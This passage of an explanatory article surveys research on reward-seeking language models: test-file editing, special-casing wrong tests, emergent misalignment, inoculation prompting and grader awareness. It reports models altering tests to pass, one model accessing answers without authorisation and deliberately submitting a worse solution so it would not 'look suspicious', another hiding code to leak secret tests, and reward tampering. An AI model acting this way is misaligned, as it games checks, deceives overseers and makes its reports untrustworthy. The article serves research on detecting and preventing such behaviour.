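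For a harder test, the team used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat: another version of gpt-oss-120b and a version of Kimi K2.5, also an open model. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had learned to seek reward more thoroughly.

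This result is stronger evidence about generalisation than a count of altered tests would be. The synthetic documents didn't mention the exploits that either model had learned, and learning only to edit test files would not be expected to change how a model builds lists. The gpt-oss model had apparently learned something broader, such as doing what graders reward. The comparison also uses the same documents before and after the cheating, so documents that happened to make graders sound more persuasive could not alone explain the rise.

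The measurement compares only the parties that the researchers chose, and some other influence, such as OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, might be stronger than the grader. A gap near zero could mean that a model isn't a reward-seeker, or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on future models that might notice an implanted belief.

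### Biases the model was never rewarded for exploiting

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already used synthetic documents in a similar way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, a model learned from these documents what reward models supposedly prefer and then behaved accordingly, even catering to supposed biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

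The update rule can't explain this by direct reinforcement of each behaviour. Suppose a model learns from documents that reward models like rhyming answers and answers that mention the weather, and then earns reward only for rhymes. "Write rhymes" fits its rewards perfectly. So does "do whatever reward models like", but only a model that had learned something like the second rule would begin to mention the weather. (Rhymes and weather are invented examples.)

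The candidate target in this experiment is whatever the language model believes reward models score highly. If reward models don't actually give higher scores for mentioning the weather, the language model will mention it without gaining anything. An observer who looked only at recorded rewards would then miss the goal, because the behaviour comes from a false belief about what earns reward. The experiment shows that a language model can connect separate tricks through an idea of what its grader rewards. The researchers supplied that idea themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

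### More cheating from honest examples

In the experiments so far, models moved towards something near the reward. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) found that a model can learn to cheat even when every training example ends in an honest answer.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with a few test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. An honest program would fail that test. To pass it, the model had to write a special case, much like the calendar agent with the wrong weekday. The experiment then had three steps:

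1. An extra instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers generated ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any cheating that remained. This left 146 examples, many of which they also checked by hand.
3. They removed the extra instruction from the prompts and trained the model to produce the honest answers.

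On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts instead, the model cheated less often than before.

The goal of solving the problem honestly fits all 146 examples, while the goal of passing every test fits none. In each example, training made an honest program more likely even though it failed the incorrect test. Yet the model moved towards special-casing the tests. If a goal gained strength only by fitting more episodes, the model should have moved away from special-casing.

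The likely explanation is in the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of it mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training made this reasoning more likely along with the honest program at the end, just as a reward of 1 strengthens every step of an episode. A short formula shows how cheating could increase as a result. Let $t$ be the chance that the model thinks about passing the tests, $h_1$ the chance that it cheats when it does, and $h_0$ the chance that it cheats when it doesn't. The overall rate of cheating is

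$$t\,h_1 + (1-t)\,h_0$$

Suppose a model thinks about the tests 10% of the time ($t$), and cheats 40% of the time when it does ($h_1$) and 2% of the time when it doesn't ($h_0$). Overall, it cheats 5.8% of the time. If training on honest answers halves $h_1$ and $h_0$ but raises $t$ to 50%, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though the model is less likely to cheat in either case.

The same formula can explain why training on these examples affected larger models differently. GPT-4o cheated more after the training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. If a model already thinks about the tests 90% of the time and training raises this only to 95%, its rate of cheating under the formula falls from about 36% to 19%. But every model cheated more when the researchers removed the instruction than when they left it in.

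Turner thinks the experiment supports his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. One reader of the post replied that training on a written line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but it is less clear that training strengthens whatever hidden computation originally produced an answer, because a network might learn an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment mainly tests the claim about written reasoning.

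Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trains on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. If cheating still rose, the written reasoning could not be the whole explanation. Models sometimes pick up a trait from text written by a closely related model, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This might explain why the effect was especially strong in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples.

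This experiment also used no numerical reward. The researchers selected answers and trained the model to imitate them. They changed the prompt between those two steps, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But the experiment shows that correct labels on the final answers don't guarantee an honest model. Azarbal later worked on the reverse procedure, in which the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on them under more tolerant prompts.

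### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In the Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when the kind of training the company uses for its own models rewards cheating. According to Højmark and colleagues, the paper found that models rewarded for unintended behaviour can become misaligned more broadly and misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

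Højmark and colleagues connect the result to reward-seeking. On their account, the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. But a model could also conclude that it is the kind of AI that cheats, and misbehave in conversations where it expects no reward. We can't tell which of these happened from the spread of bad behaviour alone.

*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training to do what they would normally forbid. In the calendar task, they might tell the agent to pass the tests by any means for this exercise. The agent writes the same special case and earns the same reward of 1, but it has now done what it was asked. MacDiarmid's team and others found that such prompts can reduce the spread of misbehaviour.

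The recorded reward fits every episode equally well with and without the added instruction, so its fit can't explain why the models turn out differently. The instruction changes whether the rewarded action was also the requested one. Unlike an audit, inoculation changes the request but not the record. According to later work cited by Højmark and colleagues, inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways, and misbehaviour may return when something in the prompt triggers it.

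Synthetic documents don't seem to be a substitute for these prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on such documents does not protect a model against emergent misalignment from cheating. The study tested the implanted beliefs in eight ways, including multiple-choice questions, practical tasks and debate. Its result is also a reason for caution about the o3 experiments, because a model may be able to repeat a belief without relying on it in everything it does. But the o3 experiments found a gap of 78 points, and a belief that had no influence on behaviour would have produced a gap near zero.

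### Grader awareness in recent models

The o3 checkpoints sometimes reasoned openly about graders. In a simple example, Højmark and colleagues report that a late checkpoint answered 4 when asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt had described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Across the team's tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Reading a model's reasoning would therefore miss some of this behaviour. On some tests, the checkpoints looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts, for instance by opening a grading script.

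Anthropic has published related findings in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise three from 2026:

- **Claude Mythos Preview (April).** The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- **Claude Opus 4.8 (May).** Early in training, the model speculated about what a grader might check and adapted its answers. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
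- **Claude Fable 5 (June).** The network represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were hard to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

The 5% for Opus 4.8 is not a rate of cheating, because a model might notice a grader and then ignore it, and careful programmers also think about what the tests will check. The Fable 5 result is more informative because it suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, which is the kind of advantage Christiano expected training to select for. However, interfering with a network's activity can also make it perform worse in general, so the fall in reward could have another cause.

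In the Mythos episode, the model could apparently have submitted a perfect solution but chose not to because it expected someone to become suspicious. This doesn't fit a simple picture of a model that wants the highest score. The model may have cared about the reward that would remain after an investigation, about what people thought of it, or about not getting caught for some further reason, and one episode isn't enough to tell which.

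METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a more direct attempt to learn about a grader when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR saw this behaviour during an evaluation, so it doesn't show what had earned the model reward in training.

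### Has anyone separated the verdict from the stored number?

Most of these experiments separate the grader's preferences from what users or developers want. None was designed to test whether a model's goal concerns the grader's judgement or the number that the software stores afterwards.

| Work | What the researchers could tell apart | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | What the grader rewards and what users or developers want | The grader's verdict and the recorded reward |
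| Marks and colleagues | What the model thinks reward models like and what has earned it reward | The reward model's score and the recorded reward |
| Azarbal and colleagues | An honest answer and the reasoning that led to it | Written reasoning and the hidden computation behind it |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheating and the intended task | The grader's verdict and the recorded reward |
| Anthropic's system cards | Thinking about graders and not doing so | Wanting a good verdict and wanting a high number |

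Even Redwood's cheating models don't separate the last two targets in the chain, the verdict and the recorded reward. When a model edits a test file, the altered tests pass and the software records that pass as usual, so the recorded reward still matches the verdict.

Tampering with the stored reward would be better evidence that a model wants the recorded reward itself. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) investigated this kind of tampering by language models. Højmark and colleagues cite it when they warn that a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process. A model that overwrites its reward gets a high number whatever the grader decided. But if it had already earned reward for editing checklists or tests, it might overwrite the number as an extension of that habit, without having wanted the number all along.

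The contrastive method could test this more directly. One copy of a model would learn that graders judge comprehensions to be better, but that a known software fault stores higher rewards for loops. The other copy would learn the reverse. If $V$ is the verdict and $N$ the stored number, the gap would be

$$R(V_f, N_{\neg f}) - R(V_{\neg f}, N_f)$$

A positive gap would mean the model follows the verdict, and a negative gap would mean it follows the number. The documents would have to make clear that the algorithm uses the faulty number and that nobody will correct it later. Otherwise, a model that wanted a high recorded reward might still follow the verdict because it expected the developers to correct the number before the update.
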